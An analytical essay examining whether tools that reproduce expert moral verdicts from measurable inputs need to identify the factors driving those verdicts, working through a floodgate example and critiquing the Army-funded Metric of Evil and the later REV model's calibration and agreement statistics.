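# Automated Moral Verdicts from Measurable Facts: Does It Suffice to Know What Shapes Expert Judgment?

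## The claim and what it leaves open

Automated moral judgment is the use of a computer program to judge the ethics of an action. The verdict can be absolute (the action is permissible, or it is not) or comparative (this action is worse than that one). Some designers write moral principles into the program. Others collect verdicts from people whose judgment they trust, and build a program that reproduces those verdicts from facts about each case. Imitation is attractive because nobody has to settle which moral theory is correct first. It also turns part of a philosophical problem into the empirical question of which features of a case influence the people the program imitates.

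Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, described a project in which the US Army paid for a tool to compare how evil two military courses of action are. They thought early results favoured the possibility of "a robust tool that produces ethical judgments using measurable and objective inputs", provided that someone could find out which factors influence experts' ethical judgments. Nobody had yet met that condition, and they left it to future research, part of which had already begun.

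In work of this kind, an expert is a person whose verdicts a study uses as its standard. A factor is any feature of a case that influences an expert's verdict, whether or not it should. If a panel judges a killing more leniently when the victims are foreigners, nationality is a factor, and an accurate model of the panel's verdicts will include it.

### A small example

Suppose a river authority must open one of two floodgates and wants to know which choice is morally worse. Its engineers estimate three harms for each gate. For each harm, they set a worst level as the top of the scale.

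| Measurable input | North gate | South gate | Worst level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Newly homeless people | 200 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Essential facilities lost | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each harm becomes a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of the worst level that it reaches. The north gate scores 30 for deaths, 20 for homelessness and 25 for facilities; the south gate scores 10, 90 and 50. The tool multiplies each score by a weight, a number for how much that harm counts, and adds up the products. The weights themselves add up to 1. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the weighted sums are:

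- North: 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 26.5
- South: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 38

Opening the south gate is therefore worse. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the sums become 28.5 and 22, and opening the north gate is worse, even though the facts are the same.

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) teaches British civil servants the same formula for choosing between policies. It separates scores, which should rest on objective evidence as far as possible, from weights, which express subjective preferences. It also warns about asking people how important a criterion is by name alone, because they give a word like "safety" a large weight even where the best and worst options barely differ on it. In the floodgate example, the weight of 0.8 applies to the whole range from no deaths to ten. If the engineers raise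 the top of that scale to 100 deaths and leave the weights unchanged, the sums become 6.9 for the north gate and 14.8 for the south, and the verdict reverses again.

The civil service method is to ask people for their weights, while calibration infers weights from verdicts. If a panel of experts judges the north gate worse, then the weights a, b and c (for deaths, homelessness and facilities) must satisfy 30a + 20b + 25c > 10a + 90b + 50c, which simplifies to 20a > 70b + 25c. Many sets of weights satisfy this. For example, if c is 0.1 and the weights sum to 1, any b below about 0.17 works. A verdict on another flood adds another inequality and may narrow the range. A real panel will probably give some verdicts that no single set of weights can satisfy together. The designer then keeps the set with the highest agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the tool and the panel give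 the same verdict.

A high agreement rate on those same floods proves little. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of a machine-learning library, explains that a model that only repeated answers it had already seen would score perfectly but be useless for new cases. Designers therefore hold some cases out of the calibration and test the tool on them afterwards. With only twenty floods, they could calibrate on sixteen, test on the other four, and repeat with a different four each time until every flood has been used once for testing. But a designer who keeps adjusting the tool after seeing its held-out score is in effect calibrating on the held-out cases too. And if the same five experts judged all twenty floods, success on the held-out floods would be little evidence of how well the tool would match a sixth expert. To test that, the designer would also have to leave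 some experts' judgments out of the calibration.

A weighted sum also assumes something about how factors combine. According to the Government Analysis Function, simple adding is valid only when the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same whatever the level of a third. But an expert's view of how many homeless families would be as bad as the loss of one hospital may depend on how many people are hurt. In that case no fixed weight for hospitals is right, and the tool needs a different formula. Reed and Jones's sentence mentions only the factors, but identification, the work of finding out what drives expert verdicts, must also establish how those factors combine.

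### Sufficient or necessary

The claim is that a robust tool is possible, provided that researchers can find the factors that shape expert judgment. On the sufficiency reading, finding these factors is enough to make a robust tool possible. On the necessity reading, any tool will fall short unless researchers find them.

People easily mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one. *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel, 2001) discusses a stock example, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." The speaker conveys that the money depends on what the hearer does. The offer also seems to imply that mowing is the only way to earn the money, but cleaning the garage might earn it too. Inferring that a condition is necessary is reasonable when hearers can expect a complete list of conditions, as with a notice on public transport that reserves a seat for passengers who are disabled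 or over 70.

Reed and Jones's sentence differs from such a notice because they follow it with a long discussion of their tool's limits. Some of those limits, such as the vagueness of the word "evil", would remain even if every factor were known. Read literally, the sentence means that knowing the factors is sufficient and at most implies that it is necessary, and the discussion of limits suggests that Reed and Jones expected other obstacles too. Both readings are still worth testing, because people deciding whether to spend years on experiments about expert judgment need to know if that work is necessary, and anyone who already has the list of factors needs to know if it is enough.

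Knowing the factors that shape expert judgment might not be enough. Experts might respond to something that no two users would record the same way, such as whether the person who opened the gate acted out of spite. Reed and Jones list actors' motives among the things that are hard to quantify. The factors might also combine in a way too complex to infer from the number of cases experts are willing to judge. Or the same expert might give different verdicts on the same case on different days, so even a perfect list of factors would leave part of the verdict unexplained. The direct test of sufficiency is to build the tool from factors that researchers have already found and measure its agreement rate on held-out cases. Studies of how consistent experts are show the highest agreement rate to expect. If a panel splits 60 to 40 on a case, no verdict can agree with more than 60 percent of its members.

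A counterexample to necessity would be a tool that matches experts although nobody knows what shapes their judgments. Such a tool is conceivable because it could measure a stand-in for what the experts care about. Suppose they care about the number of people made homeless and the tool counts flooded buildings. In residential towns the two numbers rise together and the tool matches the panel, but it stops matching when the water reaches a district of warehouses. Whether this tool refutes necessity depends on the meaning of "robust", which Reed and Jones leave undefined. If a robust tool only has to match experts on held-out cases similar to those in the calibration, stand-ins may be good enough. If it has to match them on cases unlike any in the calibration, knowledge of the real factors becomes much harder to do without.

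Stand-ins also make it harder to find the factors that shape expert judgment. A large fitted weight on flooded buildings is weak evidence that experts care about buildings. Better evidence comes from experiments that change one feature of a case, hold the rest fixed and record whether the verdict changes.

Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, have drawn a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence. Performance is producing acceptable answers, and competence is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits this distinction to Haas and colleagues (2026). *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) similarly separated predicting verdicts from the skills of picking out morally relevant features and weighting them. A model that gives acceptable answers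 for unknown reasons is the natural candidate for a counterexample to the claim that identifying the factors that sway experts is necessary. Competence requires more than identifying those factors, though, because an appropriate reason is one that should sway experts, whether or not it does.

### What "objective" can mean

Reed and Jones call the tool's inputs "objective". A reader can easily assume that the verdicts are objective too, which is a much stronger claim. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher of science Douglas (2013) distinguished eight senses of the word and argued that none reduces to another, so a process can be objective in one sense but not in another. Four meanings matter for a tool that gives moral verdicts.

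In the most modest sense, the inputs are objective if different users enter the same ones for the same case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a visitor from Mexico who may shiver through a day that a resident of Durham finds hot, though both can read 21°C off the thermometer. The reading doesn't depend on who takes it, but it does rest on assumptions about how thermometers work and what a degree is. Counts of harm also rest on conventions, such as whether a family that spends a week with relatives counts as homeless. Reed and Jones concede that their own list of inputs has this problem, since users have to sort treaty violations into major and minor ones without a sharp definition of either. Giving several people the same case file and comparing what they enter would show how objective the inputs are.

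A tool can also be objective in that the same inputs always yield the same output. Douglas calls a process procedurally objective when its result does not depend on who carries it out, as in marking a multiple-choice exam. The calculation in any fixed formula meets this standard, which can be checked by running it twice. But Douglas points out that removing individual judgment from a procedure does not remove values, since values guide the choice of inputs and thresholds. The floodgate tool is equally repeatable with either set of weights, but the two sets produce opposite verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Nixon administration, which tied social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would come automatically instead of through political bargaining. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that the index itself rests on the contestable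 ethical assumption that what a consumer prefers is better for her.

Agreement with experts is different again, and is closest to what Douglas calls concordant objectivity, which exists when competent observers answer separately and agree. Agreement rates on held-out cases measure how closely a tool matches such observers. They cannot rule out that the whole group is under an illusion, or that shared values lead all its members to overlook the same thing. Choosing the group is also difficult, because strict standards of competence make it less varied, and like-minded people can share a bias that nobody notices. A designer who calibrates the floodgate tool to hydraulic engineers may well get a higher agreement rate than one who also asks nurses and flood victims, but the higher rate would be less impressive because the engineers might share such a bias.

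The most demanding meaning is that a verdict is true whatever anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as holding that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Only some accounts of realism add that these facts are independent of human thought. Independence is itself ambiguous. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of cars, which exist because people designed them but go on existing when nobody is thinking about them. Douglas leaves independence from all human thought off the list of eight senses, reasoning that people have no practical way to check for it.

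Testing the floodgate tool could not show whether its verdicts are true. Even if users entered identical numbers, the formula returned the same result every time, and the whole panel agreed with it, the verdict could still be false. Anyone who takes the panel's agreement as a sign of truth has to argue for that connection separately, however high the agreement rate is.

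## A model fitted to experts' verdicts on historical wars

The Army-funded tool that Reed and Jones described is called the Metric of Evil. It grew out of a 2009 draft report that Gregory Tackett wrote for an Army research centre on how to compare the evil of two military events. The Army asked a team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, including Reed, to turn Tackett's proposal into a usable model and calibrate it to experts' verdicts on real wars. The team finished its technical report in 2010. The team intended the model for commanders planning an operation, who could compare two courses of action, change a detail such as the number of cultural buildings destroyed, and compare them again.

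The team designed the Metric only to reproduce experts' verdicts from measurable inputs. Its equations do not represent moral principles or the steps of human reasoning, and were not meant to.

### From categories to counts

Tackett defined evil as manifested intentional harm that causes injury, damage or loss. This definition leaves out harm that a commander foresees but does not intend, such as the deaths of families living beside a bombed bridge. The Huntsville team widened it to intentional or anticipatable harm and included damage to infrastructure and breaches of laws and treaties, but left out harm to animals and the environment.

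Tackett's version also relied heavily on its users' judgment. They placed harms on a scale of severity, estimated "hardships and sufferings", and classed every consequence as one of four orders of evil: necessary, consequential, selfish or malicious. This let them take context into account, for example by treating a killing in self-defence more leniently. But they could also class their own side's killings as "necessary" and the enemy's as "malicious", then cite the result as support for what they already believed.

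The Huntsville team replaced most of this with 27 counts. Nine count the people killed, wounded, and captured or missing among friendly forces, enemy forces and non-combatants. Four count the non-combatants who lose essential facilities, homes, jobs or other economic means. Nine more count the essential, cultural and non-essential facilities destroyed on the friendly, enemy and neutral sides. The last five count major and minor violations of international law, major and minor violations of treaties, and broken national promises. No input records any good that an action does.

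For each consequence, users enter a low and a high estimate, their confidence that the true number lies between them, and whether the harm is intended, anticipated or neither. The last option is for judging past actions. A planner might enter 50 to 200 non-combatants killed, with 80 percent confidence, anticipated. Users also set how much certainty they want from the comparison as a whole. The program calculates a low and a high figure for the evil of each course of action, merges them, and reports which course is less evil, or a tie if the two are close enough.

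### The formula

For a given set of counts, the evil E of an action is

E = Σ nᵢ^D × mᵢ^F × wᵢ

where the sum runs over the 27 consequences and

- n is the count for a consequence, such as the number of non-combatants killed;
- m is a number for intention, which the designers fix in advance for each of the three categories;
- w is the weight of the consequence;
- D, the Diminishment Factor, sets how quickly evil grows as the count rises;
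- F, the Evil Power Factor, sets how much intention matters.

Calibration sets w, D and F, so users cannot change them. Reed and Jones found encouragement for such a simple formula in the psychologist Robyn Dawes's research on weighted sums.

If D is 1, 400 deaths count as four times as much evil as 100. If D is 0.5, the formula takes the square root of the number of deaths, so 100 deaths count as 10 and 400 as 20, or twice as much evil. As D approaches 0, the result approaches 1 for any number of deaths above zero, so a single death counts almost as much as a thousand.

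To see what F does, suppose that m is 1 for intended harm and 0.5 for anticipated harm. (These two values are only for illustration.) With F at 3, they become 1 and 0.125, so intended harm counts eight times as much. Let plan A kill 100 non-combatants deliberately, and let plan B kill 400 as an anticipated side effect. With D at 0.5 and a weight of 0.9 on non-combatant deaths, the results are:

- Plan A: 10 × 1 × 0.9 = 9
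- Plan B: 20 × 0.125 × 0.9 = 2.25

Plan A is worse although it kills fewer people. Plan B would have to kill 6,400 to equal it.

Reed and Jones's explanations of D and F partly contradict their formula. They write that when D is below 1, each increase in a harm produces a progressively larger increase in evil. The formula makes the increases in evil progressively smaller. With D at 0.5, the first 100 deaths add 10, and the next 300 add another 10. This is probably a slip, because they then conclude that the occurrence of a harm matters much more than its amount, which follows only if the increases shrink.

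They also write that a high F makes intended and foreseen harm similarly evil. But in the printed formula, a higher F widens the gap between them, provided that m is larger for intended harm. Their description would fit a formula that took a root instead of a power. With cube roots, an intended death in the example would count only about 1.26 times as much as an anticipated one. The printed formula is more likely to be right. Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, thought the calibrated Metric's results suggested that experts had asked only whether a course of action directly intended civilian casualties. The printed formula with F at 3 gives intention that kind of importance, which a cube root would not.

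### Calibration

The team calibrated the Metric against the collective verdicts of 35 experts because there was no physical law, earlier model or accepted body of precedent to use instead. Twenty were Army officers, non-commissioned officers and Army civilians. The other fifteen were religious professionals, or professors with doctorates in psychology, philosophy, history or political science. The four historical cases included the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 and Operation Enduring Freedom, the American-led war in Afghanistan.

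Each expert received a packet of information and statistics on two cases. Experts first compared the sides within a case, such as the United States and the Taliban in Afghanistan, on a five-point scale from "much more evil" to "much less evil", with "neutral" in the middle. They then compared sides across cases, such as the Cuban communists at the Bay of Pigs and the United States in Afghanistan. The team converted the answers into numbers from −2 to 2, but used only the sign to calculate the agreement rate. A model that rated one side slightly worse therefore counted as agreeing with an expert who rated it much worse.

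The initial weights came from a modified Delphi procedure, in which panel members give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The team then ran the model, calculated the share of comparisons in which it matched the experts, adjusted the weights slightly and ran it again. It stopped when no further adjustment raised the agreement rate. Because this kind of search makes only small adjustments, it can miss a very different set of weights that would match the experts better. Reed and Jones also describe no held-out cases, so the agreement rate they report is for the same verdicts the team used to choose the weights.

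*Metric of Evil*, the University of Alabama in Huntsville's web page about the project, lists more participants, with 50 human raters (military experts, non-military experts and non-experts) and 12 random raters. The two numbers are consistent if the additional 15 people were the non-experts. The project measured accuracy only against the two expert groups and included the other raters for comparison.

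According to the same page, one version of the Huntsville model agreed with the experts about as well as each of the three human groups did. Its rank was slightly better than the average rank of two of the groups. The comparison favors the model, because the team had fitted the model, but not the humans, to the experts' verdicts. Suppose a large panel splits 60 to 40 on a case. A model that gives the majority verdict agrees with 60 percent of the panel. The average member agrees with only 52 percent, because 60 percent of members agree with 60 percent of the panel and the other 40 percent agree with 40 percent. A model that had learned only which way the majority leaned on each comparison would therefore outrank the average expert.

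### The weights

The team calibrated two versions of its model, one in which every input had to keep some weight and one in which weights could fall to zero.

| Measurable inputs | Every input keeps some weight | Weights can fall to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-combatants killed | 30% | 90% |
| Non-combatants wounded | 8% | 0% |
| Non-combatants captured or missing | 2% | 7% |
| Non-combatant hardship (4 inputs) | 12% | 0% |
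| Enemies killed | 2% | 0% |
| Enemies wounded | 1.5% | 0% |
| Enemies captured or missing | 1% | 3% |
| Friendly casualties (3 inputs) | 4.5% | 0% |
| Facilities destroyed (9 inputs) | 27% | 0% |
| Broken laws, treaties and promises (5 inputs) | 12% | 0% |
| D | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| F | 3 | 3 |

The version that allowed zero weights agreed better with the experts. Reed and Jones take this to suggest that some consequences people consider relevant actually distort the verdicts. But allowing zeros only adds to the sets of weights the search can choose from, so the best fit to the same verdicts cannot get worse and will usually get better, whatever the experts were thinking. If the simpler model had also done better on held-out cases, that would have been some evidence that the 24 discarded inputs did not matter to the experts.

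Some of the surviving weights are hard to believe as a description of anyone's morality. Enemies captured or missing have a weight of 3 percent, and enemies killed have none. Taken literally, the weights imply that capturing an enemy unit is worse than killing every soldier in it, unless the difference is small enough to count as a tie, and that wounding non-combatants is no evil at all. It is much more likely that the number of prisoners happened to correlate with something else in these wars, perhaps because a side that experts condemned for other reasons had also taken many prisoners.

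The share of an action's evil that comes from non-combatant deaths depends on the counts as well as the weights, so it is not always the 90 percent that Reed and Jones state. If an action kills 100 non-combatants and captures 10,000 enemies, with the same intention, the deaths contribute 9 and the captures 3, so the deaths make up 75 percent. The floodgate tool avoided part of this problem by expressing every harm as a percentage of a worst level. The Metric's printed formula uses raw counts, which favours whatever comes in large numbers. Even in the version where every input keeps some weight, a single non-combatant death outweighs ten broken national promises, so the promises could hardly ever change the verdict on a war that kills thousands.

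Reed and Jones infer from the low D that whether a harm occurs matters much more than how much of it occurs. With D at 0.5, though, 10,000 deaths still count 100 times as much as one. The experts' verdicts also provide very little evidence about D. If two actions differ only in the number of non-combatants they kill, every positive value of D makes the deadlier one worse, so the agreement rate stays the same. Changing D can change the model's verdict only when another harm or a difference in intention favors the opposite verdict, or when the totals are nearly tied.

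### Identifying factors from four wars

Four cases are too few to establish that experts judge wars almost entirely by non-combatant deaths, though that is the obvious reading of the weights. If each case had two sides, there were eight sets of actions and at most 28 pairs to compare. Many of those comparisons would be redundant, because a consistent ranking of the eight determines all 28. The model had 27 weights to adjust, as well as D and F. Since agreement depended only on which side came out worse, small changes to the weights would often leave every verdict the same, and even large changes might.

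Suppose one side in a war killed 5,000 non-combatants, wounded 8,000 and made 50,000 homeless, while the other killed 100, wounded 300 and made 2,000 homeless. If both sides' intentions were the same, any weights on these three harms make the first side worse. An expert who cared only about homelessness and an expert who cared only about deaths would give the same verdict, so calibration could not distinguish between them. Recruiting more experts to judge the same wars would give a better estimate of how opinion divides on those cases, but would not show which feature of a case was responsible for the verdicts.

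The project also calibrated the Army's initial model, which the Huntsville team had set out to improve, and the University of Alabama in Huntsville reports that it too performed very well. Two models that described harm differently could therefore both do well on the same wars, so good agreement did not single out one set of inputs.

The cases were also famous, and the experts knew which countries and groups they were judging. More than half of the experts came from the Army, and they were comparing the United States with the Taliban. Loyalty, reputation or a view about which cause was just may have shaped their verdicts, and none of these is among the model's 27 inputs. To illustrate what the model lacked, Reed and colleagues quote a participant who asked how many casualties the defence of democracy, communism or a warlord's power would justify. They concluded that the model did not adequately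 cover the factors people use. When they recalibrated it on invented scenarios, the weight on civilian casualties fell to 51 percent.

That is very different from the claim on the University of Alabama in Huntsville's web page that the results "strongly suggest" formulas and weights can capture the criteria experts use. The later assessment is better supported. On the cases used for calibration, the Metric matched experts about as well as they matched one another, although no one had identified what shaped their verdicts. This is slight evidence against the claim that identifying those factors is necessary, if a tool only has to match verdicts on cases used to calibrate it. The study did not test whether the Metric was robust in any stronger sense. It also did not test whether identifying the factors is sufficient, because it never produced a trustworthy list of factors from which to build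 a tool.

Reed and Jones say that four cases and 35 experts do not support strong generalisations, and that the dominance of non-combatant deaths may be an artefact of the sample. They rightly propose studying cases with very few non-combatant deaths but a lot of other harm, or cases that match in non-combatant deaths but differ in other respects. Yet they write that, even without further research, the finding strongly supports the roboticist Noel Sharkey's call to restrict or ban new autonomous weapons until there have been international discussions about whether such weapons can identify innocent people. This calibration adds very little support for that policy, though there may be good reasons for it.

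Reed and Jones's contrast between the experts and the military is also shaky. They see a discrepancy in how the two groups value harm to non-combatants, based on a 2006 survey of American forces in Iraq in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. But 20 of the 35 experts were from the Army, and comparing historical atrocities is a very different task from answering a survey in a war zone.

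### The limits its designers acknowledged

The Metric's verdicts are only comparative, so it can rank one plan as less evil than another even when both are impermissible. Reed and Jones point out that these pairwise verdicts can at least be combined into a full ranking, because if A is less evil than B and B is less evil than C, then A is less evil than C. Ties don't carry over in the same way. If the model treats any difference below 1 as a tie, an action scoring 9.8 ties with actions scoring 9 and 10.6, but those two don't tie with each other.

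To get absolute verdicts, the team suggests finding paradigm cases that experts agree about. Anything less evil than a clearly permissible action would be permissible, and anything at least as evil as a clearly impermissible one would be impermissible. Actions between the two would still have no verdict. The weights that the team found create a worse problem. If the impermissible paradigm is the deliberate killing of one non-combatant, and the illustrative numbers for intention are kept, that killing scores 0.9, the same as 64 anticipated non-combatant deaths. Every campaign that planners expect to kill 64 or more non-combatants would then be impermissible, including one that stopped a massacre of thousands, because no input records what an action prevents.

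The verdicts are also relative to a particular morality. The team designed the Metric to represent the values of its users or their society, and can recalibrate the weights for another group as long as both actions in a comparison get the same weights. It is unclear whose morality the 2010 weights represent, since they are a compromise between Army personnel, clergy and professors. Some participants, especially those with a background in psychology or ethics, struggled with the definition of evil as intentional or anticipatable harm, and some substituted their own. The Metric may therefore match participants' answers without matching their judgments of evil as the team defined it.

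The formula also ignores political circumstances and the reasons people had for acting, and it assumes that each weight is the same in every situation. Reed and Jones accept that a model reliable in some contexts may fail in others, and that users may have to weigh context themselves.

They are most worried about authority. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, a later discussion of such tools, also objects that the Metric gives a verdict without supporting evidence.

 

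*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) nonetheless concludes that programs like the Metric show that ethical problems can be solved automatically, although calibration and the handling of uncertainty need much more work. The Metric's agreement with a panel of experts on four wars is weak support for that conclusion.

According to Reed and Jones, even users who did the calculation by hand would learn nothing from it, because the parameters have no human significance. That seems too pessimistic about the version with zeros, which anyone can read. Its output depends mostly on which side killed more non-combatants and whether the killing was intentional. But this explains the output without justifying it, and users may not ask for a justification. Reed's work on software that helps nurse managers make staffing decisions suggested that people readily take a green or red display as certain.

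To clarify the blurred line between major and minor violations, Reed and Jones suggest borrowing a method from the psychiatrist Michael Welner, who wanted courts to have a clearer standard for calling a crime depraved. Researchers would collect the features that people associate with major violations, write a standard that users can apply without further judgment, and survey the public to see whether people agree with the results. Reed and Jones also think the Metric's limits lend some support to the computer scientist Bruce McLaren's view that any tool that gives moral verdicts must oversimplify its inputs. The team built the Metric into prototype software, but declined to call it suitable for practical use.

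## A second test with moral principles as inputs

The Huntsville team's next model, the relative ethical violation (REV) model, compares courses of action by the moral principles they violate. Reed and colleagues developed it because the Metric's counts had missed some factors, and because they had come to think that existing definitions of evil, including their own, were too specific. Ethical violation seemed easier to work with because it concerns actions and can be broken down into principles.

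The change makes the inputs less objective. Two staff officers who count destroyed bridges will probably get the same number, but they may well disagree about whether an air strike is disproportionate, because that is already a moral judgment. Reed and colleagues were aware of this, and report a common view among machine ethicists that consequences are simple to program but incomplete, while principles match human intuition better but allow more subjectivity. REV has the kind of inputs Reed and Jones had in mind only if somebody has already decided which principles each action violates.

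### Choosing the principles

The team looked for principles that recur in authoritative texts. It used the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of medical ethics, an American military guide to the law of armed conflict, and the Catholic Church's statement of just war theory. A principle earned one point for appearing in Ross, one for appearing in the medical list, and two for each of the texts about war. The team kept the principles that scored at least four out of six:

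- Civilian non-maleficence (6 points): military action should avoid harming civilians, especially on purpose.
- Proportionality (5 points): it should not cause damage far in excess of what the aggression caused.
- Necessity (4 points): it should be militarily necessary, and attempts at a peaceful resolution should have failed.
- Prospect of success (4 points): it should not inflict harm for a lost cause.

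Proper authority to order the action was excluded with three points, as were doing good and sparing combatants with two each. The selection depended on the double points for texts about war. With one point per text, necessity and prospect of success would have scored two out of four, the same as the three excluded principles, and only the other two principles would have scored more than half.

The list also comes from texts about what should matter in war. Nobody had shown that experts respond to these four principles, or only to these, so REV's choice of factors was an assumption.

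### Six dilemmas

The team wrote one scenario for each of the six possible pairs of the four principles. In every scenario, one action violates one principle in the pair and the alternative violates the other. Neither action involves the other two principles, as far as realism allowed. The last column of the table gives the action the calibrated model favors.

| Historical basis | Action and the principle it violates | Alternative and the principle it violates | REV favors |
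| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US submarine campaign against Japan, 1945 | End a blockade: civilian non-maleficence | Continue it: necessity | Continuing |
| Kashmir dispute | Ground assault: civilian non-maleficence | Air strike: proportionality | Air strike |
| US operations in Afghanistan | Urban sweep: civilian non-maleficence | Rural patrols: prospect of success | Patrols |
| Sinking of the *General Belgrano*, 1982 | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality | Sinking the transport |
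| Battle of the Bulge, 1944–45 | Surrender: necessity | Counter-offensive: prospect of success | Counter-offensive |
| Seizure of the SS *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Military recovery of a crew: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success | Negotiating |

In the scenario based on Kashmir, two nuclear-armed countries, Green and Purple, have fought over a border province for three years, with about 2,500 combatant casualties on each side. Purple's troops seize a village and hold its inhabitants. Green can either retake the village with a ground assault or bomb the Purple base that supplies the occupiers. The ground assault would cause 25 Green and about 40 Purple combatant casualties, around 700 civilian casualties and the loss of two cultural sites. The air strike would cause 5,000 combatant casualties, mostly Purple, and hit ten historical landmarks and five facilities that supply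 essential utilities. It would harm no civilians, because Purple has evacuated the area, but Purple is likely to see it as a dangerous escalation.

This design is better than the one used for the Metric, which relied on four famous wars. The survey software gave the countries random color names, which reduces the influence of loyalty and reputation. It also randomized the order of the scenarios and of the two actions. Because the principles conflict in these scenarios, experts with different priorities should at least sometimes give different verdicts.

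Each pair of principles still appears in only one story, so their effect can't be separated from that of the story's other details. An expert might choose the ground assault for fear of a nuclear war, but the calibration would record that answer as ranking proportionality above the protection of civilians. Another might think that 700 civilian casualties are out of proportion to the recapture of one village, and so reject the team's classification of the two actions. Participants never saw that classification. The team supplied it to the model in advance, so anyone using REV on a new case would have to supply one too. Tackett's original proposal had a similar weakness.

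### The raters and the search for weights

The team contacted more than 1,000 people directly, and 141 completed the online survey. Respondents classified their own expertise. The 51 military experts had training or experience from military service, or belonged to groups such as reservists and government civilians. The 35 humanities experts held an advanced degree in a field such as philosophy, psychology or history, or worked as religious leaders, counselors or social workers. The other 55 were non-experts. For comparison, the software generated 1,000 raters, each of which picked one of the five possible answers at random.

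Participants said that one action was clearly or somewhat preferable, or that neither was. The team again ignored the strength of the preference, so two raters agreed on a scenario if they preferred the same action or both answered "neither".

REV's formula is another weighted sum:

V = Σ (bⱼ − aⱼ) × wⱼ

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are how much actions A and B violate principle j, and wⱼ is the principle's weight. According to Reed and colleagues, the model suggests A if V is below zero, B if it is above zero, and neither if it is zero.

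As printed, this rule favors the worse action. If A is the ground assault, B is the air strike, and each violation is entered as 1, the weights the team later fitted give V = (0 − 1) × 1.00 + (1 − 0) × 0.25 = −0.75. The rule therefore favors the ground assault, which violates the principle with the larger weight. This is almost certainly a misprint, because if the software had followed the printed rule, the fitted weights would mean that experts considered harm to civilians the least serious of the four violations, whereas Reed and colleagues read them the opposite way.

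To find the weights, the team first tried all 625 combinations of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the four principles. For each combination, the software randomly split the 86 experts into two halves 300 times, each time using one half as the standard and measuring how well the model and all the other raters agreed with it. The team then tried about 100 small variations on the best combination, with 1,000 splits each. The weights that matched the experts best were 1.00 for civilian non-maleficence, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success.

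### Reading the agreement figures

Reed and colleagues report agreement as a statistic called gamma. As they use it, gamma is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the agreement rate is (1 + gamma)/2.

| Rater | Gamma | Agreement rate with experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REV, calibrated | −0.0650 | 46.8% |
| Metric of Evil, recalibrated | −0.2442 | 37.8% |
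| Military experts | −0.2455 | 37.7% |
| All experts | −0.2515 | 37.4% |
| Non-experts | −0.2589 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | −0.2603 | 37.0% |
| Random raters | −0.2727 | 36.4% |
| REV, civilian non-maleficence only | −0.3783 | 31.1% |
| REV, equal weights | −0.6438 | 17.8% |

With equal weights, V is 1 − 1 = 0 in every scenario, whichever sign convention is used, because each action violates one principle. The verdict is therefore always "neither", and the agreement rate must equal the share of expert answers that were "neither", which is 17.8 percent. The reported agreement rate for the random raters, 36.4 percent, is consistent with this share. They chose each action 40 percent of the time and "neither" 20 percent of the time, so they should agree with the experts in 0.4 × 82.2 + 0.2 × 17.8 = 36.4 percent of comparisons.

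Someone who tossed a coin between the two actions would do better than that. They would match half of the 82.2 percent of answers that weren't "neither", for an agreement rate of 41.1 percent. That is higher than the rate for any group of humans in the study or for the recalibrated Metric. Part of REV's lead over the experts therefore comes from never answering "neither", and part from siding with the majority, as in the earlier example of a panel that split 60 to 40.

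The coin is a fairer standard for REV than the experts are. When experts preferred one of the actions, REV favored the same one about 57 percent of the time (46.8 out of 82.2), compared with 50 percent for the coin.

The figures also suggest that no scenario came close to a consensus. On average, 46.8 percent of expert answers matched REV's, 35.4 percent favored the other action and 17.8 percent were "neither". If those proportions held in every scenario, two experts would agree about 37.6 percent of the time (0.468² + 0.354² + 0.178²), which is close to the reported rate of 37.4 percent. Near-unanimity on even one or two scenarios would have made the rate noticeably higher. This partly explains REV's low score, because no model that gives one verdict per scenario could have done much better with a panel so divided.

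*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020), a review of the field, summarizes the study as showing that such systems perform "at the level of human experts". It describes the calibration and the survey as separate steps, which makes the survey sound like an independent test, but the calibration used the survey's answers as its data. REV is still among the better-tested systems in the review. More than half of the publications covered reported no evaluation or only an informal one, and the field had no benchmarks.

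### Four weights or one ranking

Each scenario compares one violation with another, so the model's verdict depends only on which of the two principles has the larger weight. Weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would give the same six verdicts as the published weights. The team therefore found a ranking of the principles, with civilian non-maleficence first, then necessity, proportionality and prospect of success.

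Four principles can be ranked in 24 ways, or 75 if ties are allowed, and the 625 combinations in the first phase of the search already included all of these rankings. Moving the weight for necessity from 0.5 or 0.75 to 0.65 changes no verdict. Any improvement in the second phase was therefore due to chance in the random splits, unless a variation altered the ranking.

The zero weight for prospect of success doesn't show that experts ignored that principle, either, because adding 0.5 to all four weights would leave every verdict unchanged. Reed and colleagues correctly say at one point that the zero means the principle ranked below the others, but they later call it "relatively irrelevant" to the experts and suggest replacing it with a principle that would have a weight above zero. Whichever principle ranked last could have a weight of zero.

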